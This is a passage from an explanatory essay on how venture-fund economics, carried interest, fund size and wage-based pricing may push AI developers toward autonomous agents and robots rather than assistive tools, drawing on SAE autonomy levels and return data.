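# How investor incentives push AI developers toward autonomy instead of augmentation

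## What do autonomy and augmentation mean, and who pays for AI?

Automatic emergency braking helps a person drive by applying the brakes if traffic ahead stops and the driver fails to react. A robotaxi, such as the ones that Google's sister company Waymo runs in several American cities, carries paying passengers with no driver. The two share much of their technology, including software that can tell a parked truck from a bridge.

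In medicine, law, programming and most other kinds of work, AI developers can build a system that does a task alone or one that helps a person do it. Critics of the industry argue that the way investors finance AI pushes developers toward systems that act alone, and that the public ends up with more dangerous products than it might have had. Whether they are right depends partly on what "autonomy" and "augmentation" mean and on who the investors are.

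### Autonomy, automation and augmentation

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving or supervising each step. Much recent writing on autonomy concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by choosing actions and using software tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. The paper sketches five versions of one agent, all with the same underlying model, tools and request (to explain what generative AI has done to the American economy).

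In the least autonomous version, the user is an "operator" who plans the research and does the searching, while the agent suggests queries and summarises a report on demand. A "collaborator" splits the work with the agent. A "consultant" gives opinions while the agent leads. The agent contacts an "approver" only when it gets stuck or needs permission for something risky. In the most autonomous version, the user is an "observer" who can do little more than watch.

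Automation is technology taking over a task that people used to do. Augmentation is technology that helps people do their tasks better, or take on new ones, while they stay involved. Automation is different from autonomy, which is how far a system acts without human approval. Suppose a translation agency buys software, dismisses nine of its ten translators and keeps the tenth to read and approve every page. The software has very little autonomy, but nine people have lost their jobs. Automatic emergency braking does act without the driver's approval, for a second or so, but it took nobody's job because, apart from driving instructors, nobody was paid to brake for other drivers.

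Keeping a person in the job does not guarantee that the job stays a good one, either. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine an AI tool for aircraft maintenance that uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained worker through each step. A person would still do the repair, but American aircraft mechanics earn a median of $79,000 because their skills are scarce, and an airline with this tool would have no reason to keep paying for those skills. They contrast this tool with an assistant that suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and lets the mechanic take on harder faults. Even the assistant could hurt some experienced mechanics, because it helps novices compete with them. They conclude that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers.

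Not everyone finds this sorting useful. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" is. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a summary of his critique from the American think tank AEI, stresses that technology's effects on jobs are messy and depend on millions of separate business decisions. That seems a fair complaint about jobs, since nobody can say in advance whether cheaper maintenance will lead airlines to hire more or fewer mechanics. Autonomy is easier to identify, because a developer knows when a product ships whether it waits for a person's approval.

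### Two scales

Engineers have graded machines in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale today is the one that SAE International, an engineering body, issued in 2014. The version below takes the names from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and the rest from SAE's chart for the public (2021).

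| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives, and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives, and supervises constantly |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
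| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives in limited conditions | Never has to take over while the system is on |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives in all conditions | Never has to take over |

In ordinary speech, "driver assistance" usually means Level 2, although SAE uses the term for Level 1. A "driverless car" is Level 4. The big change comes between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, explains that up to Level 2 the person is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel.

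SAE defines the levels by the role designers expect a person to play, whatever the person actually does. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This matters for any argument about safety, because a Level 2 car counts as supervised on paper even when its driver is looking at a phone.

SAE's definitions leave out emergency braking because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. SAE's own magazine, SAE Update, lists it as an example of Level 0 in the chart in *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). Either way, a car maker could make its cars much better at rescuing inattentive drivers without moving up a level. Investors and others who measure progress by the SAE scale will miss such improvements.

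For office work, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, propose a Human Agency Scale that starts from the person instead of the machine:

- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best.
- H3: agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
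- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The numbers run the opposite way from SAE's, so that 5 means the most human involvement and not the least. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much collaboration their own tasks call for, and in 45.2% of the occupations the most common answer was equal partnership. (They also matched startups to tasks, and about two fifths of the matches fell on work that people had little wish to hand over.)

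They count H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to augmentation, which treats autonomy and job replacement as the same thing. This does little harm in their survey because they took their tasks from a US government database of existing occupations. If a person already does a task, an agent that does it alone is by definition replacing somebody's work. But an agent can work alone without replacing anyone's work if nobody has ever done the task.

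### Who pays, and how they get their money back

A venture fund buys shares in young companies. Its money comes mostly from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, and the fund's own partners decide how to invest it. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital’s Role in Financing Innovation*, describe a contract that has changed little since the industry's early days. A fund lasts eight to ten years, perhaps with an extension of a year or two. The partners have about five years to invest the money and the remaining years to turn the shares into cash. They collect an annual fee, often between 1.5% and 2.5% of the money they manage, and a share of the profit, usually 20%, called carried interest. On a $100 million fund that returned $300 million, carried interest would come to $40 million.

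Partners pay out the money in rounds. A startup gets enough to show whether its idea works, and investors then decide whether to put in more. Small funds that specialise in the first rounds often cannot afford the later ones, so they depend on bigger investors to step in. Lerner and Nanda point out that the tastes of those bigger investors therefore shape what the small funds are willing to back. There are few of these bigger investors. In the first quarter of 2026, five firms raised 73.1% of all new money for US venture funds, according to *Venture Monitor* (2026), a survey by the data company PitchBook and the NVCA, the American venture trade body.

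The fund earns its return at the "exit", when the startup lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it. In 2026, for example, the rocket company SpaceX listed at a value of $1.7 trillion and announced that it would pay $60 billion for Cursor, a four-year-old coding startup. A business that earns a modest, steady profit and never sells itself is of little use to a fund that has to wind up in its tenth year.

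Venture capitalists may care about more than the next giant success, contrary to the usual account, because of how they are paid. Lerner and Nanda cite Metrick and Yasuda's estimate that over $23 of every $100 that limited partners invest goes to the people running the fund, and that almost two thirds of that income comes from fees, which are paid whether the fund does well or badly. Fees reward partners for raising a larger fund and spending it quickly. They can even reward excessive caution, since a visible failure makes the next fund harder to raise.

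Venture funds are also no longer the main source of money for the biggest AI companies. In the first half of 2026, investors other than venture funds (hedge funds, asset managers, corporations) took part in US deals worth $379.4 billion, out of a total of $412.7 billion, according to the second-quarter edition of PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). Corporations' venture arms joined only 21.1% of deals, but those deals made up 82.6% of the value. Both value figures count the full size of each deal, so they overstate what these investors contributed. Still, it is clear enough that their money is concentrated in a few very large rounds.

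Large technology companies invest out of the profits of their existing businesses. When Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares in November 2026, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and four other companies bought a further $26.0 billion of stock (Anthropic, 2026). They can gain if the shares rise, and several also gain as suppliers, because AI developers buy chips from Nvidia and rent computing power from Google and Microsoft. A technology company can also develop AI inside its own group. Google's parent Alphabet is the main owner of Waymo and has no ten-year deadline on that investment. Waymo had raised $27.1 billion by the middle of 2026, and its investors valued it at $126 billion.

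Car makers pay for driving systems out of car sales, and recover the cost by charging more for the car or selling the feature as a subscription. This seems to favour systems that work in the cars they sell this year, which mostly means driver assistance.

Sovereign wealth funds invest on behalf of states. Saudi Arabia's fund put $45 billion into the Vision Fund, a venture fund that the Japanese company SoftBank opened in 2017. Lerner and Nanda report that sovereign wealth funds have also begun to buy shares in startups directly, partly out of frustration with the fees that venture funds charge. They too make money by selling shares that have risen in value, though a state can wait longer than a venture fund and may want to build an industry at home as well as make a profit.

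Stock market investors also fund AI developers. Anthropic's listing sold $93.5 billion of shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). These investors can sell on any trading day, and to profit they need only find someone who will pay more than they did. Many people will hold the shares without having chosen them, because index funds and American retirement accounts are likely to bring in ordinary savers over time (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026).

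### The claim, link by link

The argument that investors make AI more autonomous and therefore less safe is a chain:

1. Investors need certain kinds of return.
2. That need decides which companies get money.
3. The money shapes how those companies design their products.
4. The design affects safety.

Each link can hold or fail separately. The investors just described do not all want the same kind of return. A venture fund needs an exit within about ten years, whereas a chipmaker may profit from any product that uses a lot of chips.

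Even if every investor wanted an enormous success, they might not favor autonomy, because assistive products can be enormous successes too. Cursor, for example, began as an editor that helped programmers write code, though it has since added agents that do more of the work themselves.

Investors can influence how autonomous AI systems are only if developers have a choice about it. Feng and colleagues think they do, because developers can give a highly capable agent low autonomy by making it consult the user before every action. Morris and colleagues, whose scale *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside several others, suggest instead that autonomy increases as AI systems become more capable. If they are right, money mostly changes how soon autonomous systems appear. Acemoglu and colleagues think that leading firms see more profit in automating expertise than in making it more valuable,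 which is consistent with investor incentives shaping design. But they also blame an ideology among computer scientists whose highest goal is machines that surpass all human abilities. If that ideology is the main cause, different investors would end up paying for much the same products.

Cars show why people should not assume, as they often do, that augmentation is safer than autonomy. Emergency braking does not stop people from driving drunk, a risk that a robotaxi removes by having no driver. A Level 2 car relies on supervision from a driver who has very little to do, and people find it hard to take control suddenly after a machine has been driving (the handover problem). If that problem is bad enough, investors who push car companies toward full autonomy are pushing them toward safer cars.

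## Why might a venture fund prefer a long shot at full autonomy?

Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to disappoint. Lerner and Nanda note that over half the investments of even the most successful ones fail, while a few winners that are hard to spot in advance produce the vast majority of the returns. Critics who think venture capital pushes AI toward autonomy usually start from this pattern. They argue that a fund that depends on a few very large successes will look for companies that could become very large, and that a company that replaces taxi drivers has more room to grow than one that sells better brakes.

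This explains why a fund would like big prizes, but not why it would choose a long shot over a safer bet that makes more money on average. The critics' complaint is much stronger if funds do that. Whether a fund would do so depends on how skewed the returns are and how its partners are paid.

### How skewed are the returns?

In *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, Dixon (2015), of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published figures from Horsley Bridge, a limited partner that has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the investments, representing 4.5% of the dollars, produced about 60% of the returns. Dixon sorted the funds by performance and found that good funds lost money less often than bad ones, but great funds lost money more often than good ones. Great funds made up for those losses with bigger winners. Among investments that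 returned over ten times their cost, the average return was around 20 times cost for good funds and almost 70 times for great ones.

Dixon ranked the funds after the results were in, so this pattern doesn't prove that taking wild risks pays. If a hundred funds all gamble recklessly, most will do badly and a few brilliantly, and even those few will have many failures. Frequent losses at both the top and the bottom of the ranking are what we would expect if gambling simply spread funds toward the extremes.

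Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, measured the skew more exactly, using 1,808 early-stage investments from AngelList, a platform for investing in startups. Each investment was at least a year old and had either exited or changed in value. Of those that made money, 1% returned at least 22 times the original stake.

These returns fit a power law, in which the share of winners that return at least x times the stake shrinks in proportion to 1/x^(α−1). Othman estimates α, which sets how quickly big winners become rare, at about 2.3, so each doubling of the return makes winners about 2.5 times rarer. If α were 2, each doubling would make them twice as rare. Returns between 100 and 200 times the stake would then add as much to the average as returns between 10 and 20 times, and so would every further doubling. The average would be infinite,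 and an investor could justify paying any price for any startup. At 2.3 the average is finite, but the largest winners still make up a lot of it.

Investors often conclude from skewed returns that they should buy only companies that could become enormous. Peter Thiel, whose early stake in Facebook returned about 2,200 times what he invested, recommends holding seven or eight such companies. Othman draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similarly skewed returns. In simulations, spreading money equally over all 1,808 investments beat 74% of randomly chosen ten-company portfolios after fees, because a typical small portfolio misses the big winners. Many of the returns were paper values from a company's latest funding round, so the real figure could differ. If Othman is right, investors should respond to skewed returns by owning many startups, and the skew doesn't make a bad bet worth taking.

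*Venture Capital Disrupts Itself*, a study by Cambridge Associates, which advises limited partners, challenges the idea that only a handful of deals matter. It looked at the 100 investments that gained the most from each starting year between 1995 and 2012. On average, the top ten made 57% of those gains before 2000 and 40% after 1999. Even so, the top 100 accounted for at least 72% of the whole industry's gains in every year, and for more than 100% in several years when all other investments combined lost money.

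Those valuations stop at the end of 2014, and exits have since become far more lopsided. PitchBook-NVCA counts about $2.6 trillion in exits by American venture-backed companies from 2016 to 2025. SpaceX's listing alone was worth about two thirds of that amount.

### How partners can gain from a worse bet

Suppose a fund has $5 billion, makes 30 equal investments, and owns 15% of each company at exit. The partners could invest only in assistive companies (portfolio A), each with a 60% chance of a $2 billion exit, or only in companies pursuing full autonomy (portfolio B), each with a 1% chance of a $100 billion exit. Companies succeed or fail independently, and failures return nothing.

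A success in portfolio A brings in 15% of $2 billion, or $300 million. On average, 18 of the 30 companies succeed, for an average total of $5.4 billion. A success in portfolio B brings in $15 billion, but the fund averages only 0.3 successes, for an average total of $4.5 billion. A makes money on average and B loses it, so people investing their own money and looking only at the average return would choose A.

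The partners get 20% of any profit and owe nothing if there is a loss. Portfolio A needs 17 successes to earn back the original $5 billion. It manages this about 71% of the time, but usually by a small margin: with 20 successes, the profit is $1 billion and the partners get $200 million. Portfolio B fails completely 74% of the time (0.99 to the power of 30). But a single success turns the $5 billion into $15 billion and pays the partners $2 billion, and two successes pay them $5 billion. Weighting every outcome by its probability gives these averages:

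| | A: assistive companies | B: autonomy bets |
|---|---|---|
| Average proceeds | $5.4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Chance that the fund makes a profit | 71% | 26% |
| Partners' average carried interest | $0.11 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Limited partners' average result, before annual fees | gain of $0.29 billion | loss of $1.14 billion |

The partners earn almost six times as much from the portfolio that loses money. Their share works like a call option, which is the right but not the obligation to buy something at a fixed price. Here the price is the $5 billion the fund must earn back before the partners get anything. An option becomes more valuable as the outcome becomes less certain, because its holder keeps the gains while someone else, in this case the limited partners, bears the losses.

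To earn as much from assistive companies as from long shots at autonomy, the partners would need each success to sell for a little over $3 billion instead of $2 billion. Portfolio A would then bring in about $8.2 billion on average, nearly twice as much as B. If each success sold for $4 billion, A would pay the partners about $1.16 billion, and both they and the limited partners would prefer it.

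The option also rewards partners for making similar bets. If the assistive companies all succeeded or failed together, the average carried interest from A would rise from $0.11 billion to $0.48 billion with no change in average proceeds. This matters when one technology dominates the market. AI companies took almost 83% of the $515.8 billion invested in American startups in the first nine months of 2026, according to *AI takes 83% of US venture investment* (Didymus, 2026).

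### Can limited partners stop this?

Partners who lose everything may never raise another fund. Buchner and Wagner (2017), in *Rewarding risk-taking or skill?*, modelled the pay of private equity managers, whose contracts resemble those of venture capitalists. They found an incentive to take excessive risk if managers care only about their current fund. When managers also think about later funds, the incentive varies among managers.

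Another $5 billion fund with a 2% annual fee would bring the venture firm's partners $100 million a year, or roughly $1 billion over ten years, though many contracts reduce the fee toward the end. If limited partners will back that fund only when the current one makes a profit, portfolio A gives the firm's partners a 71% chance of earning those fees and portfolio B a 26% chance. With carried interest from the current fund included, their expected income is about $0.83 billion from A and $0.90 billion from B, which is close to a tie. If they expect to raise several more funds, A is worth much more to them.

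A lot depends on whether limited partners leave after a failure. Chung, Sensoy and colleagues estimate in *Pay for Performance from Future Fund Flows* that, for a typical first-time fund, the prospect of raising more money later rewards performance about as strongly as carried interest does. They also estimate that this effect is weaker for venture funds than for buyout funds, and that it fades as a firm raises more funds. Limited partners learn less about a firm's ability from its latest result when that result is mostly luck or when they already know the firm well. Partners at long-established venture firms therefore have the least to fear from a bad fund.

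Lerner and Nanda explain why limited partners rarely push back on fund managers' pay. Some of the limited partners' staff may not understand the economics of the funds, and others may hope to work at one someday. Institutions also worry, with reason, about losing access to the best funds. In the mid-1990s, the giant Californian pension fund CalPERS led a group of pension funds that demanded an overhaul of private equity pay, and venture and buyout firms shunned them.

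The timing of fundraising further weakens the discipline. Partners can ask for a new fund once they have spent the current one, when few of their companies have exited. Limited partners then have to judge a driverless-car startup by the price of its latest funding round, which can be very high long before anyone knows whether the cars work.

### Small funds and very large ones

A smaller fund is under much less pressure to find a $100 billion company. In *The Myth of the VC Power Law*, Nada (2026) gives the example of a fund that owns 8% of a company at a $1 billion exit. The fund receives $80 million, which is 1.6 times the size of a $50 million fund but only 8% of a $1 billion fund. Nada's own firm, ACME, keeps its funds small, so it has an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is correct.

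Nada also counts American exits from 2016 to 2025. There were 1,495 between $100 million and $1 billion, 342 between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 27 above $10 billion. Portfolio A looks unrealistic by comparison, because its eighteen $2 billion exits would be about one in nineteen of all the exits between $1 billion and $10 billion that decade. The 15% stake is also generous. Nada puts the usual stake at exit at 8% to 10%, even for an investor who leads an early round and keeps investing. At 10%, a $5 billion fund needs its companies to exit at a combined $50 billion to break even.

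A very large fund may ignore modest assistive companies because there aren't enough of them to absorb its capital. This seems to me a simpler and sounder argument against venture capital than the one about how funds pay their partners, since it holds even if every partner is honest with the limited partners.

Small funds also seem to do better for their investors. In Carta's *In recent vintages, $1M-$10M VC funds tend to outperform $100M+ funds*, the median $1 million to $10 million fund started in 2017 had an annual return of 13.8%, against 9.8% for funds above $100 million. Part of that return is still unrealized. Large institutions still mostly avoid small funds, because a pension fund with billions to invest gains little from a $40,000 stake, however well the fund does. Riley (2026) reports in *Team8 finds institutional money for small venture funds at a post-dot-com low* that they are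 now pulling back further.

The largest venture funds have grown much larger. Lerner and Nanda count three venture funds of $1 billion or more in 2007 and eight in 2019. SoftBank's Vision Fund, which later backed the driverless-car company Cruise, had $93 billion at its first closing in 2017, about 30 times the size of the previous record holder. According to PitchBook-NVCA, 16 funds of at least $1 billion raised $49.5 billion in the first half of 2026, while the other 389 funds raised a combined $22.9 billion.

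Lerner and Nanda found that the top 50 of 985 venture investors raised half of the money between 2014 and 2018. In the first half of 2026, just three firms (Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital) raised 48.1%. Comparing five years with six months exaggerates the change, since firms don't raise money every year. But the share going to funds above $1 billion has also risen, from 16% ten years ago to 72% so far in 2026, according to figures from the investor Jerry Neumann summarised in *Venture Is Dead (Again), Family Offices Go Direct, Founders Leave Sooner* (Retterath, 2026).

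Neumann expects these giant funds to take fewer long shots. The venture firm Benchmark raised $2 billion in June 2026, which gives each partner about $400 million to invest, up from about $120 million in 2024. Nobody can place that much in small, uncertain startups, so partners either make bad deals or buy into companies that have already proved themselves. Neumann points out that when the money per venture capitalist tripled in the 1980s, the median fund's annual return fell from above 30% to about 8%, and firms moved into buyouts. Thrive is now buying ADT, a home-security company, which is a much safer investment than a 1% chance of $100 billion.

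The worked example and Neumann's account therefore predict different behaviour from the same large fund, because carried interest rewards gambling while fees reward size and caution. Neumann's account fits the recent evidence better, since PitchBook-NVCA finds that money is concentrating in funds that back large, later-stage AI companies. Those funds still need enormous exits because they buy in at high prices, but they don't seem to be looking for companies that are very unlikely to succeed.

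### Which technologies fit a venture fund?

Even a partner who prefers long shots has to cash out within about ten years. Lerner and Nanda argue that this limits venture capital to a narrow range of technologies, those where investors can quickly find out whether a very uncertain idea works. Software fits well because a startup can put a product in front of customers within months. Energy and new materials are a poor fit because a battery that works in the laboratory may still cost too much to manufacture, and finding out takes years and requires building a factory.

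From the end of 1991 to September 2019, software deals returned 24% a year before fees, compared with 17% for hardware, 13% for healthcare and 2% for clean technology. Investors moved toward the higher returns. Charles River Ventures, founded in 1970, put its first fund into 18 companies, including an electric-car maker, a pig-farming business and a startup developing birth control for dogs. By the end of 2019, about 90% of its portfolio was in information technology.

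For most of venture capital's history, the ten-year deadline has worked against the most ambitious kind of autonomy. A driverless car needs years of testing, a fleet of vehicles and permission to use the roads, while a program that helps a lawyer draft contracts needs none of these. But an AI agent that does the lawyer's work alone is also software and can reach customers just as quickly, so the deadline discourages autonomous software much less than it discourages robots.

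Investors have also become less reluctant to fund companies that need huge amounts of capital. In the first quarter of 2026, they put $195.6 billion into just five American companies, according to PitchBook-NVCA. David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, gave a reason on the firm's podcast, which 董 reported in Chinese in *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑*. He said that too much money used to ruin a software startup, because it would hire a thousand people who then got in each other's way, but an AI company can spend the money on computing power, which improves the product directly. Nada disagrees, and thinks that too much money too early rarely helps a company. Each is defending the size of fund that his firm raises. George's point seems right for companies that train their own models, but much less obvious for startups that build on someone else's.

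Lerner and Nanda also worry about how few people make these choices. At the top 5% of venture firms, they found only 265 partners in the United States who sat on a company's board. Three quarters of them had attended an Ivy League university, Caltech, MIT or Stanford, and most of the partners at these firms worked in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), ideas consolidate around fewer decision-makers as fewer firms raise money. If this small group came to believe that full autonomy offers the best returns, founders with other plans would have few investors to turn to.

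Venture capitalists have less control after they have invested. Competition for the best startups has led them to offer founders friendlier terms, and Lerner and Nanda think that investors now supervise companies less closely than they used to. Venture capitalists probably influence how autonomous AI becomes mostly through which founders they fund, and through what founders think they need to promise to get funded.

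### How much of this is about autonomy?

Fund size and skewed returns lead venture funds to favor companies that could serve an enormous market, whether or not their products work autonomously. A $5 billion fund that owned 15% of Cursor would receive $9 billion from the sale to SpaceX, almost twice the size of the fund. The same incentives would favor a company developing a weight-loss drug.

Carried interest gives a venture fund's partners a reason to favor long shots. This pushes them toward autonomy only where full autonomy is less likely to succeed than an assistive product. That was true of driverless cars for years, while car makers were already selling driver assistance. It is less true of AI agents. Cursor, for example, added agents to an editor that already had paying customers, so its investors never had to choose between a safe tool and a long shot.

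Fund arithmetic favors autonomy only if a machine that does a whole job can earn far more than a tool for the person who does it. Many investors believe it can, because companies spend much more on wages than on software. If they are right, the largest funds have the strongest reason to back autonomy, even at long odds. Otherwise, those funds should be just as happy with an assistive product that half the world uses.

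## Why do investors see more money in selling finished work than in selling tools?

A company might pay $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books. Julien Bek, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, gave founders this example in his 2026 essay *Services* to explain why they should sell finished work. The essay divides AI products into copilots and autopilots. A copilot is a tool that a professional buys and uses. An autopilot does the work itself, and its seller charges whoever wanted the work done. A startup with an autopilot for bookkeeping could compete for the $120,000 spent on the accountant.

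### The case for autopilots

Bek thinks the same gap exists across the whole economy, with six dollars spent on services for every dollar spent on software. He gives no source for that ratio, but other investors repeat it, and Jenkins (2026), in *The Rise of AI-Native Services*, cites only Bek for it. Bek counts everything companies spend on labour in a field as the addressable market, whether they employ the people or hire an outside firm. He puts insurance brokerage at $140 billion to $200 billion and management consulting at $300 billion to $400 billion.

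Bek also thinks autopilots are safer from competition. The maker of a tool has to worry that the next version of Claude will do everything the tool does. A startup that sells finished work can use the new version to work faster and more cheaply.

He advises founders to start with work that companies already outsource. Those companies have accepted that outsiders can do the work, have a budget for it and are used to paying for a result. Replacing a contractor is also easier than dismissing staff. The startup Crosby, for example, began with non-disclosure agreements, which most companies send to outside lawyers. Startups can then move on to work that companies do in-house.

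Bek separates "intelligence" work, which follows rules, however complicated, from "judgement", which takes experience and taste. Turning a specification into code is intelligence, and deciding what to build is judgement. In programming, he thinks AI can now do most of the intelligence work on its own while people keep the judgement. He expects AI to take over more of the judgement as companies gather data on what good decisions look like.

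Many copilot companies will also want to sell finished work, but they would be taking that work from their own customers. Harvey, which Bek says is moving quickly toward autopilot, sells its AI to law firms that draft the same contracts an autopilot would. Bek sees this as an opening for new startups, and he ends by inviting their founders to email him. Sequoia makes money if the startups it backs succeed, so the essay is partly a sales pitch.

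### Paying by result

The seller of an autopilot can charge for each result instead of each user. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, costs 99 cents per resolved query, according to Stripe, which supplies Intercom's billing system. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* puts the cost of a query handled by a person at roughly $10 to $15. Sierra, a startup in which Sequoia has invested, charges $5 per resolved ticket, compared with a benchmark of $20 for a human agent, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026).

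Sellers like this arrangement because it changes what customers compare the price with. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive says that customers who pay per conversation mostly want to discuss how low the price could go, while those who pay per resolution compare the price with the cost of their own staff, which they often know.

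Most AI companies still don't charge by result. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products did, up from 18% six months earlier. But the approach has already produced one large exit. In August 2026, 董 reported in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式* that the software company Salesforce was buying Fin for $3.6 billion.

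OpenAI has also begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. This weakens Bek's claim that selling finished work protects startups from the model companies. A startup that uses OpenAI's models to answer support tickets may have to compete with OpenAI for that work.

### Robots priced against wages

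Investors in robotics reason similarly. Agility Robotics rents out Digit, a humanoid robot that mostly moves containers in warehouses, for about $8,500 a month. Beer (2026) explains in *AI Is Getting a Body* that investors used to compare robots with machine tools, which companies buy from a fairly small equipment budget. He thinks investors should now look at the wage bill, an approach that his venture firm, Alumni Ventures, calls "Payroll-TAM" (total addressable market). Agility puts its own cost of running Digit at $10 to $12 an hour and compares that with about $30 an hour for a worker.

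The customer's hourly cost depends on how long the robot works. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, calculates that a Digit working one shift, five days a week, costs about $49 an hour, roughly double the $24 to $28 that a warehouse worker costs. The two hourly costs match when the robot works around 330 hours a month, or two shifts. If a worker costs $30 an hour, the figure Agility uses, the robot would break even at 283 hours. Both calculations assume that Digit works as fast as a person. Beer points out that a robot working at half the pace costs twice as much for the same work.

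Agility published these figures while preparing to go public. Rojas (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* that the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 through a merger that valued it at $2.5 billion. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that it had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. Sankar found that nearly two thirds of those sales went to Agility's own investors. Sankar and Beer both work for venture firms, and Beer's firm holds stakes in more than 100 robotics and related companies, though he warns readers to discount Agility's numbers.

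Agility says in its merger announcement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics to Go Public Through $2.5 Billion Merger*, that its mission is to build robots that "augment the human workforce", while its *Investor Relations* page promises "fully autonomous humanoid robots". Both could be true if robots took only the shifts that nobody wants, and Beer argues that robots often fill shifts that would otherwise be empty. But empty shifts add nothing to the wage bill, so if investors measure the market by that bill, they are mostly counting jobs that people still hold.

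### How much of the wage bill can sellers keep?

A startup that replaces a $120,000 accountant won't necessarily earn $120,000. If two startups can each close the books for $5,000, they have an incentive to undercut each other, and the customer keeps most of the saving.

Sacra reports that Intercom launched Fin at $1.90 per resolution and later cut the price to 99 cents. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, so it was selling at a loss. Fin has since become about as profitable as ordinary software, and the price was still 99 cents in September 2026, according to Macha's *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?*. Intercom therefore gained as its AI became cheaper to run, as Bek predicts. But at that price, customers save at least nine tenths of what Sacra estimates a person would cost.

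*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), by Ryan Stevens of the expense-management company Ramp, estimates how much AI spending replaces each dollar of labour spending. It tracks what thousands of companies paid from 2021 to 2025 to freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic. It compares companies that relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT appeared with companies that used them less. By late 2025, freelancers' share of spending at the heaviest users of freelancers had fallen by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users, and AI's share had risen by 0.8 points.

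Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent an extra 3 cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers, and that a middle group spent an extra 30 cents. These estimates are rough. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives 5 cents rather than 3, and the middle group's result was statistically significant only in the final quarter.

Beliƫnas (2026), who writes a financial technology newsletter, told investors excited by Bek's essay that the 3 cents should haunt them. The study is weaker evidence against Bek than this warning suggests, because Stevens counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that replaced its freelancers with an autopilot from a startup would appear to have spent nothing on AI. Stevens also couldn't see the wages of the engineers companies hired to run their AI. He mostly measured what companies save when they buy a model and do the work themselves.

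Applying these ratios to Bek's six dollars gives a sense of what is at stake:

| Source of the ratio | AI revenue per $1 of labour spending replaced | Revenue if AI replaced all $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stevens, heaviest users of freelancers | $0.03 | $0.18 |
| Fin's price against Sacra's human cost | $0.07 to $0.10 | $0.40 to $0.60 |
| Sierra's price against its human benchmark | $0.25 | $1.50 |
| Stevens, middle group | $0.30 | $1.80 |

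Companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, so finished work would be a bigger market than today's software only if sellers kept more than about 17 cents of each services dollar they replaced. Sierra's price exceeds that share, but Fin's doesn't. Even the highest figure in the table is less than a third of the market Bek describes.

Sellers might earn more where workers are scarce. xskill's *The Pricing Power of Agents* reports that agents bring in 75% to 100% of a human salary in such markets, though this is an investor's impression, not a measurement. Companies may also buy more work when it gets cheaper. Bek notes that most large companies negotiate seriously with only their top 20% of suppliers, because the rest aren't worth a person's time. AI that negotiated with the rest would bring in revenue without replacing anyone. In Ramp's *Companies hire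 more after AI adoption*, companies that invested heavily in AI increased their headcount by 10% over two years. Growing companies may be more likely to buy AI, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI revenue must come out of payroll.

### When an agent costs more than a person

Bek assumes that AI will do the work for less. But George Sivulka, whose company Hebbia sells AI to financial firms, claimed in an essay published by Andreessen Horowitz in July 2026 that "humans are cheaper than software". According to the venture firm's post about the essay, which AI Will (2026) copied, the median firm pays around $80 an hour for an agent, about what a software engineer costs. Depending on how a company manages it, an agent can cost as little as $4 an hour or as much as $7,000.

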